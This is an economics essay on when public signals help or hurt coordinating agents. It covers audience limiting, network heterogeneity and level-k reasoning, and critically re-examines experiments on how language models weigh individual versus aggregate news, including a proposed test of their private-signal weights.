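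All of this assumes that agents would act efficiently if they knew the state. Angeletos and Pavan also describe an investment whose private return comes partly at other people's expense. If more than half of one component of the return is taken from others, any public or private information about that component lowers welfare, because it leads investors to pursue that component more closely. No choice of weights on the two signals would remove that problem.

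### Showing the public signal to fewer agents

If agents rely too much on a public signal, its publisher could make it less precise or show it to fewer of them. Cornand and Heinemann compare these options for Morris and Shin's goal of individual accuracy and find that limiting the audience is better. The publisher should always release the most precise signal it has, but only to a share

P* = (α + β) / (3rβ)

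of the agents, or to all of them if this comes to more than 1. Those who receive the signal estimate the state better, and because they know that others haven't seen it, they have less reason to lean on it.

For the poor summary with α = 1/8, β = 1 and r = 0.75, the formula gives a share of one half. The average expected squared error is 0.96, compared with 1 if nobody sees the summary and 1.33 if everybody does, so even this summary is worth showing to some agents. Full publication is best whenever the public signal is at least twice as precise as the private one, however strong the coordination motive is.

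Partial release can also help when Svensson's test favors disclosure, although the gain may be small. With r = 0.75 and equally precise signals, the error is lowest when 89% of agents see the public signal, but it is only slightly lower than under full release (0.67 instead of 0.68). In the copper baseline, where r = 0.5, everyone should see the summary.

Cornand and Heinemann suggest that central banks could limit a signal's audience by using newspapers with small readerships, giving speeches without broadcasting them, or publishing at irregular times. VoxEU's *Can central banks talk too much* adds that anything that reduces common knowledge of the signal has the same effect as a smaller audience. Prices might reveal the news to others, and readers might pass it on, though most would have little reason to. In Cornand and Heinemann's simulations, once the audience has reached its best size,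 a reader usually loses if it grows further. A reader gains only when private signals are more precise than the public one, the coordination motive is strong, and the reader's own signal is far from the public one.

The operator of a shared feed could control its audience more precisely than a central bank can, by sending the summary to only twenty of the forty copper agents. It would also have to tell those twenty that the others don't have it. If half the agents receive the poor summary but wrongly believe that everyone has, they give it the same weight as under full publication, and the average error across all agents is 1.17, worse than if the operator had sent nothing.

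A smaller audience also leaves some agents less well informed, and in Morris and Shin's model it gives those who read the signal an advantage in the contest to match the crowd. Limiting the audience also doesn't suit every goal. In Hellwig's economy, public announcements always help and price dispersion lowers welfare, so agents' heavy use of public information is not an overreaction that needs correcting.

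### When agents want to match particular others

The models so far treat all agents alike. In Kota Murayama's *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, agents differ in whom they want to match and how strongly. Matching is a real benefit in this model, and welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. If all agents have equally strong coordination motives, a public signal always raises welfare, and raises it more as those motives get stronger. A public signal can lower welfare when a small, tightly connected core has many followers.

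In Murayama's simplest example, Bob and Carol want very much to match each other, Ann wants to match Bob a little, and nobody wants to match Ann. Suppose Bob and Carol each put a weight of 0.95 on matching the other, and Ann puts 0.2 on matching Bob. Suppose also that each private signal is 19 times as precise as the public one, so someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of 5%. In equilibrium, Bob and Carol each give it 51% because it helps them predict each other, and Ann gives it 15%.

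Bob's action now contains a lot of public noise. Ann can follow Bob and move further from the state, or stay close to the state and fail to match Bob. If a private signal has a noise variance of 1, the public signal raises Ann's expected loss from 1.2 to about 1.6. She would be better off if nobody had seen the public signal, even though it gives her information about both the state and Bob's action.

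Ann loses only if her tie to Bob is weak but not too weak. If it were very weak, better information about the state would outweigh the trouble Bob causes, and if it were very strong, she would gain more from being able to predict Bob. The loss also requires private signals to be more than about 4.2 times as precise as the public one, so Svensson's question about how imprecise public information really is applies here too.

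The three still gain in total from the public signal, because Bob and Carol gain more than Ann loses. With these numbers, the total falls only if Bob and Carol have at least seven followers like Ann. In general, Murayama finds that the public signal can lower the total only if at least one agent relies unusually heavily on it and many others want to match that agent. This cannot happen if every tie is equally strong in both directions. Murayama suggests that dealer markets may have the harmful structure, because a few large dealers trade mostly with one another and many smaller ones depend on them.

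A follower may also prefer to keep useful information private. If only Ann had the signal, she might refuse to publish it to stop Bob and Carol from reacting so strongly. That can be the wrong choice for the group, since Ann doesn't count what Bob and Carol would gain from having a signal in common.

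## How language models weigh individual and aggregate news

The weights derived so far are for agents who know how precise their signals are and calculate correctly. Wang and Liu tried to measure the weights that language models use. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and concluded that all three put "substantially larger weights" on individual news than on aggregate news. But the tilt toward individual news in their results is modest, and the experiment cannot show whether it is a mistake.

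### Eight prompts, 720 trials

In each prompt, the model played either a 35-year-old forecasting their household's income growth for the next year or a chief executive forecasting their firm's real profit growth.

The prompt set the existing forecast at 3% and then added two pieces of news. The individual news was a +5% or −5% change in the household's income or the firm's performance, and the aggregate news was a +5% or −5% change in national GDP growth. The model replied with an updated forecast and a short rationale.

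Wang and Liu used two roles and four combinations of news to make eight prompts. They gave each prompt to each model 30 times, with no memory of earlier trials, for a total of 720 trials. Repeating the prompts shows how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same, but not whether different wording would have changed the result, so the study is narrower than the number of trials suggests.

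### The behavioral Kalman filter

A Kalman filter is a standard rule for updating an old estimate as noisy readings arrive, again with more weight on the more precise ones. Wang and Liu's "behavioral" version is

new forecast = d × old forecast + G₁ × (individual news − old forecast) + G₂ × (aggregate news − old forecast)

In the standard filter d is 1 and the errors in the two readings are independent. Wang and Liu allow d to fall below 1, which means that the agent partly discards its old forecast, and they allow the agent to treat the two errors as related. They did not estimate this model directly. Instead they fitted a simpler regression:

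new forecast = b₀ × old forecast + b₁ × individual news + b₂ × aggregate news + b₃ × individual news × aggregate news

Wang and Liu write the four coefficients as βs, but *regression weights* is a safer name because they are not precisions. If b₁ is 0.65, an extra percentage point of individual news raises the forecast by an average of 0.65 points across good and bad GDP news.

Anyone can recompute these weights from the average forecasts. For GPT-4o in the household role, the averages were:

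| | GDP news +5% | GDP news −5% |
|---|---|---|
| Personal news +5% | 7.02 | 2.38 |
| Personal news −5% | 1.25 | −4.95 |

The top row averages 4.70 and the bottom row −1.85, a difference of 6.55. Personal news differs by ten points between the rows, so b₁ is 0.655. The left column averages 4.135 and the right column −1.285, so b₂ is 0.542. Wang and Liu report 0.65 and 0.54.

The other two weights can also be checked from the four cells, which average 1.43. Dividing that average by the old forecast of 3 gives a b₀ of 0.48. Adding the two cells where the news agrees, subtracting the two where it conflicts, and dividing by 100 gives a b₃ of about −0.02. Because there are four averages and four weights, the equation always fits the averages perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the equation describes how the model forms a forecast.

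### How large the tilt is

The individual share, b₁/(b₁ + b₂), makes the models easier to compare and is 0.5 when both kinds of news count equally. The table uses Wang and Liu's published weights and includes Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model they later used to test fine-tuning.

| Model and role | Individual weight b₁ | Aggregate weight b₂ | Individual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, household | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
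| GPT-4o, chief executive | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, household | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chief executive | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3, household | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chief executive | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-7B, household | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Untuned Qwen2.5-7B, chief executive | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Every share is above one half, so the tilt is consistent, but it is small. The share ranges from 0.51 to 0.58 for the three main models, and the smallest model has the highest share, 0.62.

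DeepSeek's household weights are nearly equal, and their 95% intervals (0.37–0.44 and 0.36–0.43) overlap almost completely. But the intervals look unreliable, because they are about equally wide for every model even though some models' answers varied much more than others'. Assuming that every model's answers had a standard deviation of one percentage point would give intervals of this width.

Comparing the two cells with conflicting news is more direct, because the gap between them depends only on b₁ − b₂. DeepSeek's household forecast averaged 2.47 when the personal news was good and the GDP news bad, and 2.33 the other way round. The gap is probably not due to chance, because DeepSeek's answers varied so little in these cells, but it is only 0.14 of a percentage point.

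Wang and Liu also report that models in the chief-executive role shift their attention toward aggregate news, but for DeepSeek and GPT-4o it would be more accurate to say that they react more strongly to both kinds of news. Their weights on individual and aggregate news both rise. The share on individual news increases from 0.51 to 0.54 for DeepSeek and falls only from 0.55 to 0.53 for GPT-4o.

### A set of averages that appears twice

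The same recomputation does not reproduce the published weights for Gemini as chief executive. Its reported average forecasts (7.74, −5.43, 2.50 and 1.62) give weights of 0.70 and 0.61, not the published 1.03 and 0.83. For the published weights to be right, the average forecast after two pieces of good news would have to be about 11.6%.

The same four averages and standard deviations reappear as the results for untuned Qwen in the chief-executive role, and they don't match Qwen's published weights either. This looks like a copying error, and the tables don't show which model, if either, produced the averages. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 FLAIRS conference. Wang and Liu's abstract there repeats the original findings, and the page has no correction notice.

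The error hardly affects the tilt, since Gemini's share is 0.53 when calculated from the averages and 0.55 when calculated from the published weights. It matters more for the comparison between roles. Gemini's aggregate weight is 0.65 in the household role, and in the chief executive role it rises to 0.83 if the published weights are right or falls to 0.61 if the averages are.

### More weight is not the same as too much weight

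All forty copper buyers want to estimate the same state, but each household in this experiment forecasts its own income. News about that income is nearly a direct measurement of it, whereas GDP growth is only one influence on it.

Suppose a household's income growth is the sum of a part common to all households and a part specific to that household, with equal variances. The personal news is a noisy reading of the sum, and the GDP news is a noisy reading of the common part. If both errors have the same variance as either part, the best regression weights are 0.6 on the personal news and 0.2 on the GDP news. The best individual share is then 0.75, so by this standard all the models give individual news too little weight. If the personal news were much noisier, the best share could fall below one half.

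The prompts omit both the precisions and how closely incomes follow GDP, so there is no way to tell which of these cases applies. A 5% change in GDP and a 5% change in household income aren't equally informative, because a 5% fall in GDP would mean a severe recession, while many households lose 5% of their income in an ordinary year.

The layout may also have favored individual news, which always came first. Wang and Liu then asked in the instructions whether the broad economic trend "reinforces or contradicts" the personal update, which makes the personal update the starting point. They did not test the reverse order.

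There is better evidence that human managers give individual news too much weight, because researchers can compare their forecasts with what happened. In *Firm Expectations and News*, Born, Enders and colleagues (2025) used surveys of Italian and German firms to test whether news that a firm already had could predict its forecast errors, which it could not do if firms used the news correctly. When firms raised their forecasts because of news about themselves, results tended to fall short of the new forecasts, which means the firms had overreacted. After good news about the economy, results tended to exceed the new forecasts, which means they had underreacted.

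Born and colleagues call this "island illusion", meaning that firms underestimate how much the wider economy affects their own performance. Firms that overreacted more to their own news also had lower profits. Language models may have learned the same bias from human writing, but Wang and Liu's households and firms are fictional, so there are no actual results to compare with the forecasts.

The experiment also did not test private and public signals. "Individual" and "aggregate" describe what the news is about, while "private" and "public" describe who sees it. Individual news can be public, as when a front page reports that a large copper buyer has lost a contract, and aggregate news can be private, as when a bank keeps its GDP forecast to itself. Each model forecast alone, and nothing in the prompts indicated that anyone else had seen the GDP news, so even a model capable of applying Morris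 and Shin's argument would have had no reason to do so.

### What the other weights can and cannot show

Wang and Liu call updating rational if the weights on the old forecast and the two pieces of news sum to one and the two pieces of news don't interact. For GPT-4o acting as a household, the weights sum to 1.67. Wang and Liu take such departures from one as evidence of irrationality.

Whether the weights should sum to one depends on what "+5%" means. If it is the measured growth rate, the new forecast should be a weighted average of 3%, 5% and 5%, with weights that sum to one. If it means that growth was five points better than expected, a rational agent keeps its whole old forecast, giving it a weight of one, and adds a fraction of each surprise. The total then exceeds one whenever the agent responds to the news.

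Wang and Liu describe the news as "shocks" and unexpected changes, which suggests the second meaning. The models mostly seem to have treated it that way too. After two pieces of good news, all except DeepSeek in the household role gave average forecasts above 5%, and DeepSeek in the chief executive role forecast exactly 8% (3 plus 5) in all 30 trials. A sum above one is therefore weak evidence of irrationality.

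The old forecast was 3% in every trial, so b₀ reflects the average answer. A b₀ below one therefore does not necessarily show that the models discarded part of their old forecast. A model that kept its old forecast but was pessimistic in general would also have a low b₀.

The negative interaction, b₃, is even harder to interpret. Wang and Liu see it as a "cognitive discount", in which each piece of news counts for less because the other is present. But every trial included both pieces, so the experiment can't show how much either would count alone. The averages don't fit the description either. For GPT-4o as a household, a ten-point improvement in personal news raised the forecast by 5.77 points when GDP news was good and by 7.33 points when it was bad, so bad aggregate news made individual news count for more.

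A simpler possibility is that the model combines the two pieces of news and reacts more strongly when the total is bad. GPT-4o's household forecast rose by 4.02 points after two good pieces and fell by 7.95 after two bad ones. That pattern also produces a negative b₃. Telling the explanations apart would require trials with only one piece of news and trials with changes larger or smaller than 5%.

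### Training a model to be "rational"

Wang and Liu then tested whether training could remove these departures from their rational benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They used 1,000 examples generated by a rule they considered rational, with weights of 0.4 on individual news, 0.2 on aggregate news and 0.4 on the old forecast.

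This rule gives individual news twice the weight of aggregate news. Its individual share of 0.67 is higher than that of any untuned model in the study, so the training could not test whether the tilt toward individual news can be removed. With training, the individual share rose from 0.62 to 0.66 for the household and from 0.57 to 0.62 for the chief executive.

Wang and Liu conclude that training reduced the biases without eliminating them, partly because the weights still did not sum to one. The household averages suggest another explanation. After training, the model answered 6%, 4% and 2% in three of the four cells, with no variation across 30 trials. Keeping the whole old forecast of 3% and adding 0.4 of the individual news and 0.2 of the aggregate news gives exactly these answers. With a weight of 0.4 on the old forecast, the answers would have been 4.2%, 2.2% and 0.2%. Most likely,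 the training examples treated the news as surprises, and the model learned this rule instead of the stated one.

The fourth cell, with two pieces of bad news, averaged −0.49% where the learned rule gives zero. This difference accounts for the whole remaining interaction. Wang and Liu report that the interaction is no longer statistically significant, but it falls short of significance only because their interval assumes far more noise than the tuned model produced. The model still reacted too strongly to double bad news when judged by the actual spread of its answers.

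Even so, the test shows that an operator can train a small model to follow chosen weights quite closely, so the weights that Wang and Liu measured are not fixed features of language models.

### Whether newer models show the same tilt

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment on 2026 models, and the models Wang and Liu used are now well behind the best. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, give some reason to expect different results from stronger models. They gave language models questions that psychologists had designed to reveal biased beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five of ten correctly, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

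In a separate task, models saw 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Wang and Liu also used, expected past movements to persist for longer than they did, as people do. Larger models judged this persistence more accurately. Bini and colleagues tested no 2026 models, and their results don't indicate whether the individual share would rise or fall in those models. In Wang and Liu's task, a more rational model might well rely more on individual news.

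The nearest evidence from a 2026 model comes from *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026), which had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers behind 6,075 responses to a survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve. For each response, the model predicted how optimistic the officer had been about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. It received a description of the firm and could search the web for information from before the survey date. Where possible, it also received the officer's earlier answers, which were the most useful information.

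Without those earlier answers, the simulated executives' scores within a quarter were only 26% as spread out as those of the real executives, even though the model was given each firm's industry, size and location. With the earlier answers, the figure was 90%. A record of an agent's past judgments may therefore do much more than a description of its employer to make its view of the economy distinctive.

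Graham and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to treat the earlier answers as strong evidence, so these results don't show how it would weigh them without that instruction. The model was also predicting a person's opinion, not the economy. Still, nothing in these results suggests that it neglects aggregate conditions. The average simulated score varied more from quarter to quarter than the real average did, with a standard deviation of 9.5 compared with 6.7.

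### Single cases against statistics

A general preference for single cases over statistics could explain the tilt. People sometimes give more to one named victim than to a large group described only by statistics, although this effect is small and some researchers doubt it. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 language models for this effect by asking how much of $5 they would donate after reading about either a named individual or the number of people affected.

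On average, the models gave $4.06 to the named individual and $3.79 to the group, but they differed widely. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to the individual and $3.18 to the group, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave $5.00 and $4.13. GPT-5.2 gave more to the group ($3.95) than to the individual ($3.27). DeepSeek-R1 also favored the group, and Claude Opus 4.6 may have favored it very slightly. Asking models to reason step by step strengthened the average preference for the individual, unless the instructions told them to think about lives saved per dollar.

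In Raiyan's experiment, DeepSeek-V3 donated $4.32 to the individual and $3.61 to the group, one of the larger gaps in the study. When forecasting in Wang and Liu's household role, the same model weighted individual and aggregate news almost equally. A model's tendency to give more to a named victim is therefore a poor guide to how it will weigh a firm's order book against a market summary.

Experiments that give models the same evidence either case by case or as a statistic are closer to forecasting. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles, either stating the odds or showing a history of outcomes. Models trained to reason at length behaved much the same in both formats, while conversational models behaved quite differently depending on the format. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference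 between the two groups.

Zaroukian, in *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, gave GPT-4o mini the results of 100 coin flips or draws from a bag, 70 of one kind and 30 of the other. The model saw either the totals or the full list and then predicted the next ten results. The format made no overall difference, but its effect differed between coins and draws. When the model had the full list, it often miscounted, in one case finding 62 black balls and 48 white ones among 100 draws. An agent that reads hundreds of its employer's orders one by one could make the same kind of error, which would leave its private signal less precise than its data could support, whatever weight it gave that signal.

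*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with heavy use of language models relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while essays people wrote on their own drew more on personal experience. Together, these studies give little support to the idea that language models generally prefer the single case. The preference that Wang and Liu found may be specific to their task, in which the model had to forecast the single case itself.

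## What the measured weights imply for agents who must coordinate

In Wang and Liu's results, models typically gave individual news about 55% of the combined weight on the two kinds of news. Suppose the forty copper buyers used models that weighted their own data and the market summary in the same proportions, so that κ = 0.55. The baseline game, where the two signals are equally precise and r = 0.5, can then illustrate how much this tilt toward their own data could matter. This is only an illustration, because Wang and Liu stated no precisions and did not ask their models to match anyone else's actions.

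### The baseline game with a private weight of 0.55

A buyer with readings of 98 and 104 would now bid 100.7, compared with 102 in equilibrium. Across the group, dispersion rises from 0.11 to 0.30 and common error falls from 0.44 to 0.20. If each signal's error has a standard deviation of 4, the standard deviation of bids around their average rises from 1.3 to 2.2, while the typical error of the average bid falls from 2.7 to 1.8.

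Whether the group is worse off depends on which of these its goal penalizes. The table compares the group's loss with the loss in equilibrium for three of the goals considered earlier.

| Private weight κ | Only individual accuracy counts | Distance from the average is also costly | Distance between pairs is also costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 (Bayesian weight) | −10% | +13% | +29% |
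| 0.55 | −9% | +21% | +43% |

The same bids leave the group slightly better off in the first column and clearly under-coordinated in the other two. A metals exchange that needed only the average of the forty bids would benefit, because the expected squared error of that average falls from 0.45 to 0.21.

Using the lowest and highest shares for the three main models, 0.51 and 0.58, changes the last figure to 31% or 52%. The assumption about precision matters much more. If a buyer's own data were about 2.4 times as precise as the summary, 0.55 would be the equilibrium weight.

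It could also be far too low. With r = 0.75 and the poor summary considered earlier, which is one eighth as precise as a buyer's own data, rational buyers have an expected squared error of 1.33. Buyers that give the summary 45% of the weight whatever its quality have an expected squared error of 1.92. A bad feed can therefore hurt an agent with a fixed tilt toward its own data more than an agent that leans on the feed to match others.

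### Two sources of the gap

In the baseline, ignoring the coordination motive raises an agent's weight on individual news from 1/3 to 1/2, and an extra tilt toward that news raises it to 0.55.

The first part makes up about three quarters of the gap in weights. The tilt adds disproportionately to the loss because losses grow with the square of the distance from the best weight. When distance between pairs lowers payoffs, the tilt accounts for about a third of the extra loss.

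Wang and Liu's models forecast alone, so their experiment provides no evidence about the larger part of the loss. We would need to know whether a model's κ falls when r rises. If it does, most of the loss in the table could disappear even if the tilt remained.

Even a single buyer that took the others' bids into account would bid quite differently. Suppose it knows that the other thirty-nine use a κ of 0.55. Its best estimate of the state is 101 and it expects the others to bid 102.35 on average, so it bids about 101.7, which corresponds to a κ of 0.39.

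### Limited depth of reasoning

Equilibrium assumes that agents follow the chain of guesses about guesses to its end. Economists who doubt this often use *level-k* models, in which an agent follows the chain for only a few steps. In the version that suits this game, a level-1 agent ignores the others and bids its best estimate of the state. A level-2 agent chooses the best response to level-1 agents, a level-3 agent to level-2 agents, and so on.

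With equally precise signals and r = 0.5, the private weight at each level is the sum of one and the previous level's weight, divided by four. It falls from 0.5 to 0.375, 0.344 and 0.336, approaching 1/3. The copper buyer's bids at these levels are 101, 101.75, 101.94 and 101.98. Each step closes three quarters of the remaining distance, so a level-2 buyer is already most of the way to equilibrium.

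Depth of reasoning matters more when the coordination motive is strong. With r = 0.9, agents at levels 1 to 4 place weights of 0.5, 0.275, 0.174 and 0.128 on the private signal. Even the level-4 weight is noticeably above the equilibrium weight of 0.09.

None of these levels produces a weight above one half when the signals are equally precise, so shallow reasoning alone cannot explain an agent with κ = 0.55. The agent may, for example, also be treating its own data as more accurate than they are.

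### How people play the game

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested a two-player version of Morris and Shin's game on 288 participants in Strasbourg, most of them students. In each round, the computer paired people at random and drew a number between 50 and 450. Both members of a pair saw the same public hint, and each also saw a private one. Every hint was within 10 of the number, and the two kinds were equally accurate. Each participant then chose a number and lost points for its squared distance from the true number, their partner's choice, or both. After each round, they learned the true number and their partner's choice.

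When only accuracy counted, participants in the main sessions gave the private signal an average weight of 0.51. They knew that the two signals were equally accurate and treated them about equally. With r = 0.25, the private weight was 0.48–0.49, compared with 0.43 in equilibrium. With r = 0.5, it was 0.42–0.48, compared with 0.33, and it did not move closer to equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds. Even when participants had only to match their partner, they gave the private signal a weight of 0.18–0.33, although using it could only make matching harder.

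People put less weight on their private signals as the coordination motive grew, but still more than in equilibrium. With r = 0.5, nearly all groups stayed above 0.375, which puts them between level 1 and level 2. Because the game penalized distance between partners, a weight of 0.44 implies a loss about 15% above equilibrium, compared with 43% for a weight of 0.55.

Cornand and Heinemann also asked participants to guess their partner's estimate of the number. The correct private weight in that guess is 0.25. Participants used 0.43 on average when asked early in the experiment and 0.28 after many rounds of the game. They seem to have underestimated how much a shared signal reveals about what other people think, though experience may have helped. This mistake explains only part of their behavior, since in one session with r = 0.5 it would lead to a private weight of 0.30, but participants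 used 0.475.

In *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014) varied the accuracy of the public signal as well as r. Their 108 participants in Lyon played in fixed groups of six. Private signals always lay within 10 of the state, while the range of the public signal's error changed between stages.

| Range of public error | Equilibrium κ, r = 0.5 | Observed κ | Equilibrium κ, r = 0.85 | Observed κ |
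|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| ±10 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| ±20 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

In the middle row, where the signals are equally accurate, participants reached the equilibrium with r = 0.5 and behaved roughly like level-2 agents with r = 0.85. In the other rows, they gave an accurate public signal too little weight and an inaccurate one too much. With r = 0.5, they weighted their own signal and the public one almost equally even when the public signal's errors ranged twice as widely.

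They made the same mistake when they only had to estimate the state. Their private weight was 0.28 when it should have been 0.10, and 0.64 when it should have been 0.90. Cornand and Baeriswyl conclude that misjudging the signals' precision affects people's reliance on public information more than the coordination motive does. That makes it even harder to infer a motive to coordinate from weights alone.

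It is not clear why participants in Lyon reached equilibrium at r = 0.5 when those in Strasbourg did not. The Lyon participants stated an estimate of the state before choosing, and could only choose numbers between their two signals. Small differences in design can matter a lot. *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games* (Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel, 2019) found that the design of such games greatly affects how far people appear to use level-k reasoning. *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games* (Shapiro, Shi and Zillante, 2009) found that how well level-k models predict play varies considerably with the coordination motive and with how evenly information is spread. A single private weight is therefore weak evidence of how deeply someone reasons.

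The experimenters set r in both of these laboratory games. In *Public information and the concern for coordination* (Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2021), 252 participants in groups of six chose r themselves before seeing their signals. In theory they should all choose r = 1 and then copy the public signal, since matching one another is easier than guessing an unknown number. With equally precise signals, they chose an average r of 0.63 in one treatment and 0.53 in another. They put weights of 0.37 and 0.40 on their private signals, while equilibrium would require 0.29 and 0.32 given their choices of r. Level-2 reasoning would give roughly 0.35 and 0.38, so these groups fell just short of level 2.

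In the same data, individuals responded too weakly to a stronger coordination motive. In the first treatment, a participant's weight on the private signal was 0.17 lower at r = 1 than at r = 0, while the best response to what the others were doing would have been a fall of about 0.3. In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) found that when people have to acquire their information, reactions can also be weak because some participants pay too little attention to the public signal.

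Shallow reasoning isn't always bad for the group. Cornand and Heinemann prove that if agents stop at level 2, a more precise public signal never makes them less accurate, so Morris and Shin's best-known warning no longer applies. With r = 0.75, level-2 agents have an expected squared error of 0.94 with the poor summary and 1 without it. But if coordination is valuable to the group, more precise private signals may do harm when agents stop at level 2.

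### How deeply language models reason about other players

The best-known test of depth of reasoning is a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned without limit, they would all choose 0. A player who expects an average of 50 chooses 33, one who expects others to choose 33 chooses 22, and one who expects others to choose 22 chooses 15.

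In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 in this game, which shows no strategic reasoning. The 72 human participants expected more reasoning from the models than that, and chose 23 on average against them, compared with 29 against other people. People who share a market with language-model agents may therefore overestimate how many steps of reasoning the agents take.

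Later models guess much lower. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models of 2025 guessed around 18 while people guessed around 37. In the two-thirds game, a guess of 18 would correspond to between two and three steps. If agents took as many steps in the copper game with r = 0.5, their private weights would be within about 0.01 of equilibrium.

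Teo's own results give reason to doubt that the skill carries over so easily. He ran open models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in the guessing game and in a ten-round game in which players contribute to a common pot. People in the second game usually start by contributing about half of what they have, then give less as they see what others do. Models of every size kept their contributions flat or raised them. They cooperated more when told that the game had no fixed end, but they kept contributing even in a round they were told was the last. Teo concludes that a model recalls a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and keeps to it, without reasoning through the specific situation.

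These models are small and old, and the guessing game is famous enough that a model could have learned good answers from text about it. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more useful here because it tests stronger models in a less familiar game. Fifty GPT-5 agents each had a private value for a joint project and saw a public price for joining it. The project was worth more to each participant when more agents joined. Liu and colleagues compared the number who joined with the equilibrium number at six prices.

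When agents had no history of play, participation typically missed the equilibrium by 6.7 agents if the benefit from others' participation was weak and by 14.0 if it was strong. The agents also reacted too little to the price. Equilibrium participation falls by 10 agents for each one-unit increase on the paper's adjusted price scale, but GPT-5's participation fell by 8.3 with the weak benefit and 3.9 with the strong one.

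We can translate these figures into steps of reasoning. If each agent treated the others' participation as fixed, the numbers would fall by 7.5 and 2.5 per unit. If each expected the others to respond to the price in that way, the numbers would fall by about 9.4 and 4.4. GPT-5's results lie between the two in both cases. That resembles the depth of reasoning of Cornand and Heinemann's participants, although erratic choices could also make the response to price look weaker.

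When prices rose steadily, showing the agents three earlier rounds cut the typical miss to 0.8 with the weak benefit and 5.6 with the strong one. When prices jumped up and down in narrowing swings, the misses were 7.3 and 14.2, no better than without any history. The equilibrium depends only on the current price, so the order of past prices would not affect the choice of an agent that worked it out. Liu and colleagues infer that the models were extending trends more than reasoning about one another.

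Their results only partly fit that account. In another sequence without a steady trend, labeled "diverging", three rounds of history reduced the miss to 3.3 with the weak benefit and 8.8 with the strong one. The models may have learned something about how others respond to prices, even if a trend made learning easier.

None of this directly tests how much weight agents put on private signals, because each agent in the joint project knew its own value exactly and no hidden state connected the private values to the price. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which language models play Morris and Shin's two-signal game.

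### A direct test

Such a run would not be hard to design. Each agent would see its own reading, the market summary's reading, the precision of each, and a payoff rule. It would then submit a bid. A regression over many pairs of readings would give the agent's average private weight. The state should come from a wide range, so that agents have no useful prior expectation.

The experimenter would vary r, the two precisions, and what agents know about who reads the summary. The table gives the private weight each of five hypotheses predicts. Except where noted, the signals are equally precise and agents know that everyone sees the summary.

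| Condition | Equilibrium reasoning | Level 2 | Accuracy only | Fixed weight | Tilt plus equilibrium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| r = 0.5, only this agent sees the summary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| r = 0.5, summary three times as precise | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
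| r = 0.5, own data three times as precise | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The last column describes agents that overestimate the precision of their own data by a factor of about 1.2, expect others to do the same, and otherwise reason fully. At r = 0.5 they are almost indistinguishable from level-2 agents that judge precision correctly. At r = 0.9 the weight they put on their own data falls to 0.11, while that of the level-2 agents falls only to 0.28. A researcher who tested only r = 0.5 could easily mistake a biased estimate of precision for shallow reasoning.

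Asking each agent to estimate the state before it bids, as Cornand and Baeriswyl did, would also help explain its bid. If the estimate already puts 55% of the weight on the private signal, the agent is misjudging the signals' precision or preferring its own data. If the estimate is correct but the bid equals it, the agent is ignoring the coordination motive. Also asking what the agent expects the others to bid on average would show whether it fails to predict them or predicts them well but doesn't adjust its bid.

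*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2026 experiment with language models in simpler coordination games, supports that last possibility. Information about the other player changed the models' beliefs but had little effect on how well they coordinated. For the copper buyers, the equivalent comparison is between the second and fourth rows of the table, where both signals and the payoff stay the same and only the agent's knowledge of who reads the summary changes. A further version could use a prompt that does not say who reads the summary, as ordinary prompts don't, to find out what models assume.

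The test should also separate the effect of the news's topic from the effect of who sees it. In half of the trials, all agents could see the news about one firm while only one agent saw the news about the whole economy. If agents still give extra weight to the firm's news, then Wang and Liu measured a preference for a topic, which is little evidence about private signals. The test should also vary the order in which agents see the two pieces of news.

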